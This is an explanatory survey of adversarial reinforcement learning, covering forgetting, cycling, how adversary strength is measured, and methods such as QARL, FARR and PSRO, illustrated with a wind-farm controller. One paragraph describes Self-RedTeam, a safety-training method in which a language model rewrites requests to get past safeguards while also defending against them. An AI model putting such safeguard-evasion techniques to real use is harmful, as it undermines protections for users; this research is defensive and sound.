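More information can sometimes remove such a conflict. The wind-farm controller receives the current value and the ten previous values of each reading, which cover about the last 100 seconds. Two attacks that look identical at one moment may look different over that period, and the controller could then respond to each correctly.

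Non-transitive cycling also fails the test. A player who switches from scissors to rock will lose to paper even with a perfect memory, although *A Comparison of Self-Play Algorithms Under a Generalized Framework* (2020) uses the phrase "cyclic catastrophic forgetting" for agents that circle through strategies in a version of rock-paper-scissors. In the disc game, joint training could at best find the agent at the center, which ties with everyone, whereas for any single opponent on the rim, a specialist can be trained to win. If a joint network falls short of the specialists, the cause might therefore be a cyclic game, a real conflict, a network that is too small or poor training, so the test is more informative when the joint network succeeds.

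*Can Deep Reinforcement Learning Solve Erdos-Selfridge-Spencer Games?* (Raghu, Irpan and colleagues, 2018) studies a game with a known optimal strategy. Each turn, an attacker divides its pieces into two groups. The defender destroys one group, and the pieces in the other move up a level. The attacker wins if a piece reaches the top. A piece d levels below the top is worth 1/2ᵈ, and the defender's best rule is to destroy the more valuable group. The surviving group is then worth at most half the total, and moving up doubles its value, so the total never rises. If it starts below 1, no piece can reach the top, where it would be worth 1. The same rule then beats every attacker, which rules out both cycling and conflict.

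Raghu and colleagues found that defenders trained against an optimal attacker did much worse against a weaker one that divided its pieces unevenly. This was overfitting to one opponent rather than forgetting, because the defenders had never trained against the weaker attacker. They also found signs of forgetting when they trained a defender on a game with few levels and then on one with more. Training in this order helped at easy settings, but at hard ones the second stage interfered badly with the first.

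Across eight seeds, the defenders that trained in turns with a learning attacker did noticeably better against the unfamiliar, uneven attacker than those that trained only against the optimal one. Training against a changing opponent can therefore produce a more general skill, at least when a general solution exists and is simple.

### When robustness costs clean performance

A protagonist may do poorly in clean conditions without having forgotten anything. Li, Lv and colleagues (2025), in *On the Tension Between Optimality and Adversarial Robustness in Policy Optimization*, compared ordinary training with training against an adversary that falsifies what a simulated robot observes. They tested both policies in clean conditions and under six kinds of attack:

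| Task | Clean return, ordinary training | Clean return, adversarial training | Worst attack, ordinary training | Worst attack, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3081 | 2101 | 79 | 1001 |
| Walker2d | 4662 | 2095 | 336 | 1270 |
| HalfCheetah | 5048 | 1412 | −213 | 1079 |
| Ant | 5381 | 1709 | −3107 | 1648 |

Adversarial training cut the clean return by 32 to 72 per cent. The adversary is part of the training objective from the beginning, so this loss can occur without the controller forgetting a clean skill it learned earlier. The loss seems to come from making the controller robust, though theory suggests that it is avoidable in some tasks. *Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Q-learning with Bellman Infinity-error* (2024) proves that the best clean policy is also the most robust one, provided that no permitted disturbance changes which action is best.

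Li and colleagues attribute the gap to the difficulty of finding good policies. A very strong adversary creates many local optima, which are robust but poorly performing policies that no small change improves. Gradient training gets stuck at them even though a better policy exists. Adjusting the adversary's strength during training improved both clean and robust returns. If this explanation is right, practising old tasks would not fully restore clean performance, because forgetting did not cause the gap.

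The theorem does not cover the wind farm. Its two turbines stand in an east–west line, and in the experiments the wind came from within 3 degrees of due west (267 to 273 degrees). The adversary could shift the direction reading by 10 degrees, so a reading of 268 degrees could come from wind on either side of the line, and the right way to steer may differ between the two. Other readings might resolve the ambiguity, but the adversary can falsify those too. Robustness on this wind farm could therefore require giving up some clean performance. Training one controller in clean conditions and against the saved adversaries at the same time would help show how much.

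### Losing the ability to learn

A controller may also fail because its network has become worse at learning, a problem called loss of plasticity. Klein, Luther and colleagues (2024) define it in *Plasticity Loss in Deep Reinforcement Learning* by comparison with a new network. For example, a controller that has already trained against ten adversaries might reach a power gain of 5 per cent after another 250,000 steps, while a freshly initialised one reaches 9 per cent with the same training. The old network has then lost plasticity, regardless of how much it remembers about the first ten adversaries. Common symptoms include very large weights and units that no longer respond to their inputs.

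Forgetting and plasticity loss need different remedies. Resetting part of a network can restore its ability to learn, but it also erases what that part had learned. An off-policy method can relearn some of it from saved experience, but PPO cannot.

Little of the research concerns opponents that learn. Klein and colleagues focus on single agents, and *Plasticity-Enhanced Multi-Agent Mixture of Experts for Dynamic Objective Adaptation* (2026) reports few applications to multi-agent coordination. It adds that an agent's training is less stable when its teammates or opponents are also learning. When *MEAL* (2025), a benchmark for multi-agent learning, repeated a sequence of ten tasks, performance declined and the share of inactive units grew. The decline was smaller than in earlier single-agent work, possibly because each task had its own output layer. A controller that faces unlabelled adversaries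 does not have a separate output layer for each one.

*Towards Understanding the Impact of Plasticity Loss on Reinforcement Learning* (Bordne and Biedenkapp, 2026) examines a case closer to false sensor readings, training SAC on three simulated control tasks with different amounts of random noise in the observations and actions. Noise could speed up the loss of plasticity on harder tasks but help the network keep learning on easier ones. In the hardest noisy settings, the main problem was instability in the network's estimates of future reward, not a gradual loss of plasticity. A learned adversary could have a different effect because, unlike random noise, it adapts to the controller.

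Plasticity loss probably does not explain the wind-farm controller's dip in performance in clean conditions, because the controller later recovered. It could still have learned more slowly than a new network, but the study did not test this.

### The collapse in Territory Paint Wars

Singh (2026), in *Territory Paint Wars*, recorded an especially sharp loss of skill in a simple competitive game. Two agents, Pink and Green, move around a 10 × 10 grid and claim the squares they land on. An agent can also lock a square so that its opponent can never take it. The agent with more squares after 250 steps wins. Two agents that move at random each win about half the time.

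Pink and Green learned at the same time by PPO, using separate networks. An earlier version had won only 26.8 per cent of its games against a random player after 84,000 episodes, and Singh traced this to five faults in the implementation, such as a bonus for locked squares that far outweighed all other rewards. With those faults fixed, Pink won 73.5 per cent of its games against a random player at episode 8,000 but only 21.6 per cent by episode 12,000. Pink still won about half its games against Green throughout this period, so the usual measure of progress did not show the decline.

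Pink ended up much worse than a player that had learned nothing. Similarly, the two-weight controller's error against the first adversary rose above its starting value. New training can replace a useful skill with behavior that is harmful against the old opponent.

If only wins count, the final pair cannot have been a Nash equilibrium, although Singh describes it as one between two narrow specialists. In a symmetric zero-sum game, an equilibrium policy at least breaks even against any opponent, and Pink lost heavily to a random one. Green could have raised its win rate from about 50 to more than 75 per cent by moving at random. But the agents also earned points for claiming and locking squares. A win contributed only 1 of the 5 to 30 points in a typical episode, so the agents may have been learning something other than how to win.

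To remedy the collapse, Singh replaced Green with a random player in 20 per cent of training episodes. After 12,000 episodes, Pink's win rate against a random player averaged 77.1 per cent over ten seeds, with a standard deviation of 12.6 points and a range from 55.7 to 93.9 per cent. The network could thus learn to beat a random player while also training against Green, which suggests that forgetting caused the collapse. Singh calls the collapse "competitive overfitting", which is compatible with forgetting, since Pink may have lost its earlier skill by adapting too closely to Green.

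The collapse comes from a single run, which weakens the comparison. Singh's significance test treats that run's 21.6 per cent as a fixed value when comparing it with the ten later runs, and so ignores how much runs without the remedy might vary. The gap is more than four times the standard deviation of the later runs, so an unlucky seed is a poor explanation unless results vary much more between runs without the remedy. How often the collapse would happen is unknown.

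The random player was an unfamiliar opponent for the first agent, but the remedy made it part of the training. The 77.1 per cent therefore shows that regular practice preserved one skill, but does not show that Pink could handle opponents it had never met. Practice did not always preserve the skill, either. In one run, Singh kept the random episodes but stopped scaling the network's inputs to a common range. Pink's recent win rate against Green reached 97 to 100 per cent, but its final win rate against a random player was only 12.6 per cent.

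Pink and Green were both learning continuously, so frozen opponents cannot be the only cause of such losses. Training against only the latest opponent was enough to cause them here.

### Protecting old behavior inside the network

Practicing against old opponents requires the engineer to keep them or know how to recreate them. Other methods try to preserve earlier behavior in the network itself. Elastic Weight Consolidation (EWC) estimates how much each weight mattered to earlier tasks and penalizes changes to the important ones. Nolle and colleagues tried it with PPO on the parking tasks. They measured how much performance on each earlier task changed, on average, from when the agent learned it to the end of training. The average change was −0.904 with plain PPO and between −0.820 and −0.764 with EWC, so most of the forgetting remained. A stronger penalty also tended to reduce how much earlier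 training helped with new tasks.

The two-weight controller shows one reason why EWC may help so little. Its first weight has four times the importance of its second, because the first adversary's readings were (2, 1) and importance grows with the square of the reading. If training with EWC ends at the least penalised weights that fully handle the second adversary, the error against the first is 1.06 degrees instead of 1.44. To eliminate the error, training would have to preserve 2w₁ + w₂, but EWC penalises changes to each weight separately.

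Kaplanis, Shanahan and Clopath (2019), in *Policy Consolidation for Continual Reinforcement Learning*, restrain the policy's behavior instead of its individual weights. In most of their experiments, the agent is a chain of eight policy networks, and only the first acts and learns directly from reward. Penalties pull each network's behavior toward that of its neighbors, so recent behavior gradually passes down the chain while older behavior restrains the acting network. Each network is also penalized for changing its own behavior, four times as heavily as the network before it, so the last network's penalty is 16,384 times as large as the first's. The method needs neither stored opponents nor a signal that the opponent has changed.

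Kaplanis and colleagues tested for forgetting in a simulated sumo match between two four-legged robots. Both robots used the same policy, unlike a protagonist and its adversary, and that policy trained only against its latest version. The researchers saved earlier versions during training and matched each final agent against them.

The final consolidated agents beat almost all their earlier versions and lost narrowly to only a few from late in training. Several versions of PPO did worse. Those with a weak or self-adjusting penalty on policy changes lost to many of their earlier versions, while the results of the standard clipped version varied widely. PPO with a strong penalty showed little forgetting but was weaker than the consolidated agents at every stage. By the end of training, the consolidated agents were better on average than every PPO version, but only marginally better than the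 self-adjusting one. These results come from three runs of the method.

These matches do not show that less forgetting was the reason. Slowing policy changes can also reduce cycling, as the moving references in regularised self-play do. Training a single agent against all the saved versions together could have helped distinguish the two effects, but Kaplanis and colleagues did not do this.

Another experiment suggests that the chain does not store complete old skills. Kaplanis and colleagues alternated between two versions of a walking task, one with a small-legged humanoid robot and one with a big-legged one. The consolidated agent improved at both over the course of training, while none of the PPO versions learned both. Yet after each switch, all eight networks, including the slowest, quickly got worse at the task that had just stopped. The penalties compare the networks' actions only in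 states that the acting network currently visits, so they do little to protect behavior in situations that only an earlier task or opponent would produce.

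## Why does one scheme produce a stronger adversary than another, and how is strength measured?

On the wind farm, the strongest adversary came from either Self-Play or the Arms Race, depending on which controllers the adversaries attacked. Each score describes a pair of opponents, so ranking adversaries requires first choosing the controllers they face.

### Reading a cross-evaluation matrix

Suppose a training run saves a protagonist and an adversary at each of three iterations, giving P1 to P3 and A1 to A3. The entries are invented values of the protagonist's reward, so lower values are better for the adversary.

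| | A1 | A2 | A3 | Average | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P1 | 5 | −10 | 2 | −1 | −10 |
| P2 | −8 | 5 | −9 | −4 | −9 |
| P3 | 1 | −12 | 5 | −2 | −12 |
| Average | −0.7 | −5.7 | −0.7 | | |

Each protagonist scores 5 against its own partner, on the diagonal of the table, but loses at least 9 to some other adversary. A plot of the diagonal scores alone would be flat and could be mistaken for convergence. P1 has the best average and P2 the least bad worst case, so the choice of which controller to install depends on the summary used. Drawing a controller at random for each episode would be safer than using any single one. If the engineer draws P1, P2 and P3 with probabilities 13/64, 33/64 and 18/64, the average reward is −2.8 against every adversary in the table. This is the highest average reward that any mixture of these controllers can guarantee, though it is far below the diagonal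 score of 5.

Entries below the diagonal show how a later protagonist scores against an earlier adversary. P1 scores 5 against A1 but P2 scores −8, so the protagonist lost that defense in the second iteration. Entries above the diagonal show how an earlier protagonist scores against a later adversary. P1 scores −10 against A2, which means A2 found an attack P1 could not handle. If both sides were making lasting progress, the entries below the diagonal would stay high and those above it would be low. Here both halves contain large losses, which suggests forgetting or cycling.

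A2 does the most damage on average but none to P2, so its rank depends on which protagonists the run saved. If training had stalled for a while and the run had saved P2 four times instead of once, A2 would rank as the weakest adversary with the same policy. Its average would be −0.3, compared with −4.3 for A1 and −4.8 for A3.

### Four yardsticks of strength

Researchers commonly score an adversary against its own training partner, all saved protagonists, or a fixed expert, or by a test with newly trained opponents. The score against its own partner is the least informative, because a drop in the protagonist's reward can mean either that the adversary improved or that the protagonist got worse.

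An average over saved protagonists covers more cases, but near-copies among them can distort it, as the example shows. It can also overstate the strength of a scheme's adversaries if the scheme's protagonists are weak, as may have happened on the wind farm.

A fixed expert gives every adversary the same target, but its design may hide differences between them. On the wind farm, the PyWake expert chooses yaw angles from the sensed wind speed and direction, and the turbines apply those angles relative to the true wind direction. According to Quick and colleagues, false readings can therefore at worst reduce the expert's output to that of a farm that does not steer. Four of the Arms Race adversaries pushed it close to that level, so an adversary that could do far more harm to an ordinary controller would score about the same.

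Training a new opponent takes more computation and can test either side. Researchers measure a protagonist's robustness by freezing it and training a new adversary against it, which approximates its exploitability. To measure how hard an adversary is to defend against, they would freeze the adversary and train a new protagonist. In the table, every adversary has some protagonist that scores 5 against it, so this second test would rate all three as equally weak, including A2. An adversary can therefore badly damage controllers that weren't trained against it and still be easy to counter. Damage to unprepared controllers matters more to an operator who expects an unfamiliar attack. The damage that remains after a defender has adapted is a better measure of the adversary's policy as a solution to the game.

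A new adversary can also learn poorly, so comparisons between protagonists are fair only if their new adversaries have the same learning method, force limit and training time, preferably with training repeated over several seeds.

### Rating checkpoints across seeds

*ShuttleArena* (Ding, 2026) rates checkpoints, or saved versions, of policies that learned to play badminton in a simulator. Each checkpoint played 200 rallies against each of 30 fixed opponents, saved every 200,000 steps up to 6 million. With 200 rallies, a win rate near 50 per cent has a margin of error of about 7 percentage points.

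To combine these results, Ding used the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each policy i a rating ρᵢ and sets its chance of beating policy j to

exp(ρᵢ) / (exp(ρᵢ) + exp(ρⱼ)).

On the Elo scale, a lead of 50 points corresponds to winning about 57 per cent of rallies, and a lead of 100 points to about 64 per cent. A single pairing of 200 rallies is barely enough to detect the 50-point lead, but 30 pairings contain 6,000 rallies, which reduces the margin of error on the combined win rate to about 1.3 percentage points. Because policies from all five seeds face the same opponents, they can be rated on one scale even if they never play each other.

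Ding used the ratings to compare two ways of choosing training opponents. When training drew mainly on recent checkpoints, ratings leveled off around 3 million steps. When training continued from that point with a wider range of older opponents, ratings kept rising until 5 or 6 million steps. Individual seeds varied, but the average gap persisted.

But a rating cannot represent a non-transitive game. In rock-paper-scissors, the model would give all three moves the same rating and predict a 50 per cent chance for each pairing, although the result of every pairing is certain. Ding therefore also reports the full matrix for one training run, in which some later policies do unexpectedly badly against certain earlier ones.

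Rating controllers and adversaries this way would require a definition of winning. On the wind farm, for example, the controller might count as winning if it produced more power than a farm without steering. But a 1 per cent loss and a 39 per cent loss would then count the same, so a rating could not replace the power figures.

### What could make an adversary stronger

Few experiments change one feature of adversarial training while holding the others fixed. Most explanations of why one scheme produces stronger adversaries than another are therefore conjectures, some better supported than others.

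One likely reason is the number of updates the adversary gets. Schott and colleagues report in their survey that practitioners typically give the adversary more updates per round than the protagonist. Too many protagonist updates against one frozen adversary lead to overfitting, forgetting and oscillation. More adversary updates bring the adversary closer to a best response, so the protagonist trains nearer its worst case. But Schott and colleagues also warn that training becomes unstable when the adversary changes too much between rounds, which extra updates can cause. The survey includes no experiment comparing update ratios, so the advice is a convention. Its best support is the proof for linear systems, where the adversary finishes learning before each protagonist step.

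The number of updates does not obviously explain the wind-farm results. The Arms Race and SSP runs collected 512 steps from each of six simulators before each update, or 3,072 in all, while Self-Play collected 2,048 from one. An iteration of 250,000 steps therefore contained about 81 batches in the first two schemes and 122 in Self-Play. All three schemes split their batches into groups of 64 steps, so each made about 3,900 gradient steps per pass over an iteration's data. Self-Play's networks did learn from fresher data, but nobody has tested how much that helped.

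Training against a frozen opponent may matter more. The wind farm's Arms Race adversaries may have learned to exploit weaknesses specific to their latest opponent, which would explain why they became less harmful to the PyWake expert. A protagonist that keeps learning can remove such a weakness, so the adversary has to find another attack. The wind-farm study did not test this explanation separately.

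Safety training for language models provides more direct evidence. In *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) argue that attackers and defenders trained in sequence overfit to each other's flaws, so the attackers exploit obsolete weaknesses. In their method, Self-RedTeam, one model plays both roles. As attacker it rewrites a request to get past safeguards, as defender it answers the rewritten request, and a separate model judges the answer. Its attacks were 17.8 per cent more diverse in meaning than those of an attacker trained against a fixed defender. The fixed-defender attacker used a single tactic in 86.3 per cent of its attacks, while no tactic exceeded 30 per cent under Self-RedTeam. The fixed-defender attacker still succeeded often against the defender it had trained on, so measuring only its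 success rate would have missed how narrow it was. Self-RedTeam's defenders were also more robust than defenders trained on a fixed set of attacks. These comparisons isolate the effect of having an opponent that adapts. They do not show that simultaneous training is better than alternating training, because Liu and colleagues did not test the latter. The two roles also share one set of weights, unlike a controller and its adversary, so training the defender directly changes the attacker.

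A weak protagonist could also limit how strong its adversary becomes. Suppose a badly trained walking robot falls within a second and scores 20 points undisturbed, and a well-aimed push cuts that to 18. The adversary can gain at most 2 points by learning where to push. Against a robot that scores 1,000, the same push might reduce the score by 600, giving the adversary much more to learn from. This explanation is plausible but untested, and the wind farm results offer some evidence against it. Self-Play's adversaries dominated their partners and still did the most damage to the expert. The Arms Race adversaries also consistently beat their partners, so Self-Play was not the only scheme with weak partners.

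An adversary's strength also depends on what it can observe. On the wind farm, the adversary sees the true state, including the real wind direction, while the protagonist sees only the falsified readings. The adversary can change each error by a tenth of the limit per step, so it needs ten steps, or 100 seconds, to reach the full error. The controller's record of past readings covers about the same period, so if the adversary then holds the error constant, the record soon contains no trace of the build-up. These advantages may help explain why adversaries did well under every scheme. They cannot explain the differences between the schemes, because all three gave the adversary the same information. Training another adversary on the falsified readings alone would show how much the information helps.

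The limit on the adversary's force has a more certain effect, since a larger limit allows every attack that a smaller one does, plus stronger ones. Adversaries from two studies are comparable only if their limits match. According to the survey, most researchers choose the limit by trying a range of values, then keep it fixed while the protagonist improves.

### When the adversary is too strong to learn from

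A stronger adversary does not necessarily train a stronger protagonist. A policy learns by comparing actions that lead to different rewards, and an overwhelming adversary can make every action lead to the same low reward.

*Solving Parameter-Robust Avoid Problems with Unknown Feasibility Using Reinforcement Learning* (So, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes the extreme case. In an avoid problem, the controller has to keep a system out of unsafe states, such as a collision, indefinitely. Suppose an adversary picks the weather and starting speed for a self-driving car, and can choose a snowstorm at a speed where no driver could keep control. Every policy crashes in those conditions, so every policy has the same worst-case score. A car that trains only in that snowstorm gets no practice in the bad weather it could have handled.

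Adversarial training can even teach the protagonist to fail. In *Feasible Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning for Underspecified Environments*, Lanier, McAleer and colleagues (2022) built Lava World, a small grid in which an adversary hides a goal and the protagonist searches for it. The protagonist loses 1 point for each step without finding the goal, for up to 20 steps. If it steps into the lava around the platform, it loses 15 points and the episode ends. The adversary can place the goal in the lava, and under ordinary adversarial training it learned to always do so. Searching the platform then loses the protagonist 20 points, so it learned to jump into the lava immediately, and it would do so even when the goal was within easy reach.

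In these examples no policy can succeed, but an adversary can also stop an untrained controller from learning a task that a skilled one could do. This happens most easily when rewards are sparse, as in a version of the cart-and-pole task where the controller earns nothing until it has swung the pole upright. If the adversary keeps knocking the pole down, the controller may never earn a reward. Starting with a weaker adversary can help, but not if the final adversary can still choose impossible conditions.

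### Starting with an adversary that acts at random

Reddi, Tölle and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning via Bounded Rationality Curricula*, weaken the adversary by making its choices more random. Their method, Quantal Adversarial Reinforcement Learning (QARL), rewards the adversary for unpredictable actions as well as for the damage it does. The temperature, α, determines how much unpredictability counts. At the equilibrium, the probability of an action that does damage d is proportional to exp(d/α). If the adversary can choose between a push that does 3 units of damage and one that does 1, it picks the more damaging push 55 per cent of the time at α = 10, 88 per cent at α = 1 and almost always at α = 0.1. The same quantal response equilibrium appears in regularised self-play, but QARL lowers the temperature almost to zero by the end of training.

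QARL adjusts the temperature to the protagonist's progress:

1. Draw several temperatures from a probability distribution that starts high.
2. Train the adversary and then the protagonist at those temperatures.
3. Shift the distribution toward zero, provided that the protagonist's average return stays above a set minimum and the shift is not too large.
4. Repeat until the adversary is almost fully rational.

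Reddi and colleagues compared QARL with RARL and three other forms of adversarial training on 15 simulated control tasks, with ten seeds each. MixedNE-LD adds random noise to the learning updates to help training escape poor solutions. Curriculum Adversarial Training (CAT) raises the adversary's strength on a preset schedule, and Force Curriculum raises the adversary's force limit as the protagonist improves. They measured performance against a new adversary trained on the frozen protagonist, and robustness to changes such as a different mass or friction, with no adversary present. The percentages are relative to SAC trained without an adversary.

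| Method | Performance | Robustness |
|---|---|---|
| RARL | −5.7 | +10.1 |
| MixedNE-LD | −16.6 | +20.0 |
| CAT | −18.0 | +11.7 |
| Force Curriculum | −14.7 | −3.3 |
| QARL | +4.2 | +48.7 |

Four of the five methods produced controllers that performed worse than one trained without an adversary. Reddi and colleagues attribute this to the large forces they allowed, which hindered learning. Force Curriculum adapts to the protagonist much as QARL does but performed far worse, so starting with an easier opponent does not by itself explain QARL's advantage. QARL may do better because a random adversary can still push hard, which gives the protagonist early practice with large disturbances that are not aimed at its weaknesses.

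QARL also worked in a maze where a four-legged robot had to reach a goal through wind from one side. The robot learned to anchor itself with one leg and move with the other three, and it could withstand wind four times as strong as in training. RARL converged to a policy that did not reach the goal. QARL's protagonist receives the adversary's temperature as an input, an advantage that a real controller would lack, though Reddi and colleagues say this input is not strictly necessary.

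### A retest, and a more stable value estimate

A later study found much less difference between QARL and RARL. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *UACER*, trained both again on four of the tasks, with five seeds each, as baselines for a method of their own. These are the average returns against a new adversary trained on each frozen protagonist:

| Method | Cartpole, sparse reward | Walker | Hopper | Cheetah |
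|---|---|---|---|---|
| RARL | 107 | 258 | 14 | 268 |
| MixedNE-LD | 0 | 233 | 15 | 227 |
| CAT | 0 | 229 | 10 | 193 |
| QARL | 111 | 254 | 9 | 293 |
| UACER | 335 | 342 | 97 | 313 |

QARL did not clearly beat RARL on any of these tasks, and its average was lower on two. The cartpole averages are especially unreliable. RARL averaged 107 with a reported spread of 183, and QARL averaged 111 with a spread of 189. Since returns on this task cannot be negative, one seed must have supplied most of each total. Wu and colleagues label these spreads standard errors, but they are too large for that and are probably standard deviations. The retest makes QARL's advantage less certain, but it does not overturn the earlier result because it covers only four of the original 15 tasks.

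UACER leaves the adversary's force alone and tries to make learning steadier. Each side normally uses a network called a critic to predict future reward, and the prediction goes out of date whenever the opponent changes. UACER trains several critics for each side and combines them as

average prediction + β × standard deviation of the predictions.

The weight β starts at 1, which encourages exploration by favoring actions whose value the critics disagree about, and decays almost to zero during training. This version of UACER builds on QARL, so the difference between the last two rows measures what the group of critics adds. The gain is large on three tasks and modest on Cheetah.

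Wu and colleagues also measured the average drop in performance from one evaluation to the next. On the sparse cartpole task, it was 17 per cent for UACER, 36 per cent for QARL and 56 per cent for RARL. On Cheetah, UACER was less steady than every method except QARL. The theory behind UACER is weaker than these results, because the proof that the combined prediction approaches the true value assumes that the average of a finite number of unbiased critics is exact, when it can still be wrong. Even an exact prediction would not guarantee that the two players converge.

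### Keeping the task solvable

Another approach limits the adversary by what the protagonist could still achieve. Schott, Gherbi and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning*, adjust the size of each attack so that the best policy for coping with it can still earn at least

worst-case return + α × (clean return − worst-case return),

where α is now a fraction between 0 and 1. If a robot could earn 1,000 points undisturbed and 200 under the worst attack, α = 0.3 would leave at least 440 within reach. The adversary can attack hard on open ground, where the robot can recover, but has to hold back on a narrow bridge that the robot must cross.

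The value of α also affects how cautious the protagonist becomes. Roughly, a safer route is worth taking if it raises the worst-case score by more than α/(1 − α) times the amount it lowers the clean score. A detour that lowers the clean score by 10 points has to raise the worst-case score by about 4.3 points at α = 0.3, but by about 23 at α = 0.7. In the experiments, training with intermediate values of α produced controllers that coped with a wider range of attack sizes than training with fixed or randomly drawn sizes, without losing clean performance.

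Lanier and colleagues' method, Feasible Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning (FARR), excludes impossible conditions. The designer sets a minimum return λ, and a condition counts as feasible if some policy can achieve at least that return in it. FARR estimates the best achievable return for each condition the adversary might choose by training a separate policy on it. If the estimate is below λ, the adversary receives a large penalty, so its best strategy is to choose the hardest feasible conditions. In Lava World, with λ = −10, the adversary stopped hiding the goal in the lava and the protagonist learned to search the platform.

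The researchers also tested FARR on three simulated robots, with an adversary that chose the distribution of sideways forces on the body. Ordinary adversarial training consistently led to forces that no policy could overcome, and the protagonists failed to learn. FARR's protagonists did better in the worst feasible condition. Checking which conditions were feasible took a great deal of computation, because each robot required seven training runs for each of 121 combinations of settings. FARR tries new conditions at random instead of training an adversary to find them, and this random search would become impractical if the adversary controlled many settings.

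Feasibility-Guided Exploration, a method from So and colleagues, learns which conditions are feasible as training proceeds. In a deterministic simulator, one safe run proves that a condition is feasible, whereas a crash may only mean that the current policy is poor. The method therefore trains a classifier on the conditions that some policy has already survived and the results of the latest runs. It then draws training conditions from three sources: the original distribution, conditions that the classifier does not yet classify as feasible, and a "rehearsal" store of difficult conditions that an earlier policy survived.

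Across tasks in the MuJoCo simulator, the resulting policies stayed safe in over 50 per cent more of the difficult conditions than those from the best existing method, in a comparison that included RARL and FARR. So and colleagues counted a condition as feasible if any tested method could make it safe, so their count may omit solvable conditions where every method failed. In one task, a hopping robot had to avoid falling through a small gap between platforms. Once the robot was safe everywhere else, about a third of its training went to the gap, and it eventually learned to recover there.

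Both additions to the original distribution were necessary. In a driving task, the policy learned to handle far fewer difficult cases when training left out the conditions not yet classified as feasible. Without the rehearsal store, the policy lost more of the easy cases, and training became unstable.

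## Does keeping old or multiple opponents prevent these failures?

Arms-race training discards old opponents. Keeping them, or training several opponents at once, could reduce forgetting because the protagonist keeps practicing against attacks it has met before. Either approach could also reduce cycling, because a policy that counters only the newest opponent does badly against a mixture. In most experiments that compare the approaches, protagonists trained against several opponents do better against unfamiliar ones than protagonists trained against only the latest. The benefit ranges from very large to barely measurable, though, and attackers that keep training have still beaten some of the resulting policies.

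### Rules for choosing an opponent

The methods differ mainly in how they choose the opponent for the next training episode. Fictitious self-play draws uniformly from the pool, so it needs no record of past results. But as the pool grows, the learner spends more of its time on opponents it already beats easily.

Prioritised fictitious self-play avoids this by using past results to choose opponents. In their experiment with three net-carrying drones and one evader, Gavin and Bronz score the learner from 0 to 1 against each stored opponent and draw opponents with probability proportional to (1 − x)², where x is the score. For the pursuers, a quick catch scores close to 1, and a crash or an escape scores 0. An opponent against which the learner scores 0.5 is drawn 25 times as often as one against which it scores 0.9. Gavin and Bronz use this rule for half the episodes and the latest opponent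 for the other half. They add a new policy to the pool only after it performs well enough against the whole opposing pool, which keeps out policies that now fail against many old opponents.

Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, introduced policy-space response oracles (PSRO). PSRO measures how every stored protagonist does against every stored adversary, finds the equilibrium of the game defined by the resulting payoff table, and trains a new policy for each side against the other side's equilibrium mixture. Several other schemes are special cases, including the arms race, which puts all the probability on the latest frozen opponent, and fictitious play, which spreads it evenly over the frozen opponents.

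These rules all draw from frozen opponents, whereas the adversaries in a population keep learning.

### One round of PSRO

The two-sensor game can serve as a starting table. Protagonist P1 relies on sensor A and P2 relies on sensor B, while adversary A1 falsifies A and A2 falsifies B. At the equilibrium, the protagonist plays P1 a third of the time, the adversary chooses by a fair coin, and the average return is 6. One round then goes as follows, with invented results for the new policies:

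1. Train a new protagonist against the coin-flipping adversary. Suppose this produces P3, which relies on sensor B but ignores sudden jumps. It earns 9 against A1 and 5 against A2, an average of 7.
2. Train a new adversary against the mixture of P1 and P2. Suppose this produces A3, which makes both readings drift slowly, A more than B. It holds P1 to 3 and P2 to 6, an average of 5.
3. Run P3 against A3 to complete the table. The drift is too slow for P3 to notice, so it earns 6, the same as P2.
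4. Solve the larger table.

| | A1 | A2 | A3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| P1 | 2 | 10 | 3 |
| P2 | 8 | 4 | 6 |
| P3 | 9 | 5 | 6 |

In the new equilibrium, the protagonist plays P1 one time in eight and P3 the rest of the time. The adversary plays A2 three times in eight and A3 five times in eight, and the average return is 5.625. The protagonist no longer plays P2 because P3 does at least as well against every adversary. The adversary no longer plays A1 because the new protagonist mixture would earn about 8.1 against it.

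The round also gives a range for the value of the full game. If P3 and A3 are true best responses, the value lies between 5 and 7, because the old protagonist mixture averages at least 5 against any adversary, and no protagonist averages more than 7 against the old adversary mixture. If reinforcement learning missed a better response, the true range is wider.

The next protagonist will train only against A2 and A3, so it may lose its defense against A1. PSRO can correct this because A1 stays in the payoff table. If the new protagonist does badly against A1 and the equilibrium would otherwise rely on that protagonist, A1 regains some probability and later protagonists train against it again.

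The rules lead to quite different training. Suppose P3 is the current learner, and its scores are its returns divided by 10. The next opponent then has these probabilities, in per cent:

| Rule | A1 | A2 | A3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latest only | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Uniform | 33 | 33 | 33 |
| Prioritised by (1 − x)² | 2 | 60 | 38 |
| Half latest, half prioritised | 1 | 30 | 69 |
| 70 per cent uniform, 30 per cent prioritised | 24 | 41 | 35 |
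| PSRO equilibrium | 0 | 37.5 | 62.5 |

### What the guarantee covers

PSRO can stop the four-turn cycle in the game J = xy. Suppose both sides start at 1. The adversary's best response is −1, and the protagonist's best response to that is also −1. An arms race would keep cycling through the four combinations of 1 and −1, but PSRO has now stored both values for each side. At the equilibrium of the payoff table for these stored strategies, each side plays 1 half the time and −1 half the time. Neither side can improve on this, so training stops.

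As with averaging, only the mixture is safe. The newest protagonist, x = −1, is still as exploitable as a policy can be in this game. In the sensor table, P3 alone can earn as little as 5, while the mixture averages at least 5.625 against the stored adversaries.

*Policy Space Response Oracles* (Bighashdel, Wang and colleagues, 2024) surveys PSRO and its history. Before PSRO, researchers in co-evolution, who evolve rival populations of programs, had built archives to preserve traits that stop being useful and later become useful again. One such archive, the "Nash memory" of 2003, kept the policies that formed an equilibrium among those found so far. According to the survey, PSRO training with equilibrium mixtures eventually reaches a Nash equilibrium if the game has finitely many strategies and each search has some chance of finding an improvement where one exists.

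PSRO can take a very long time to converge. In the worst case, it has to store every strategy in the game, as it does with the three strategies in rock-paper-scissors. A neural controller has far too many possible policies to enumerate, so the convergence guarantee provides little assurance about a controller after ten or twenty rounds.

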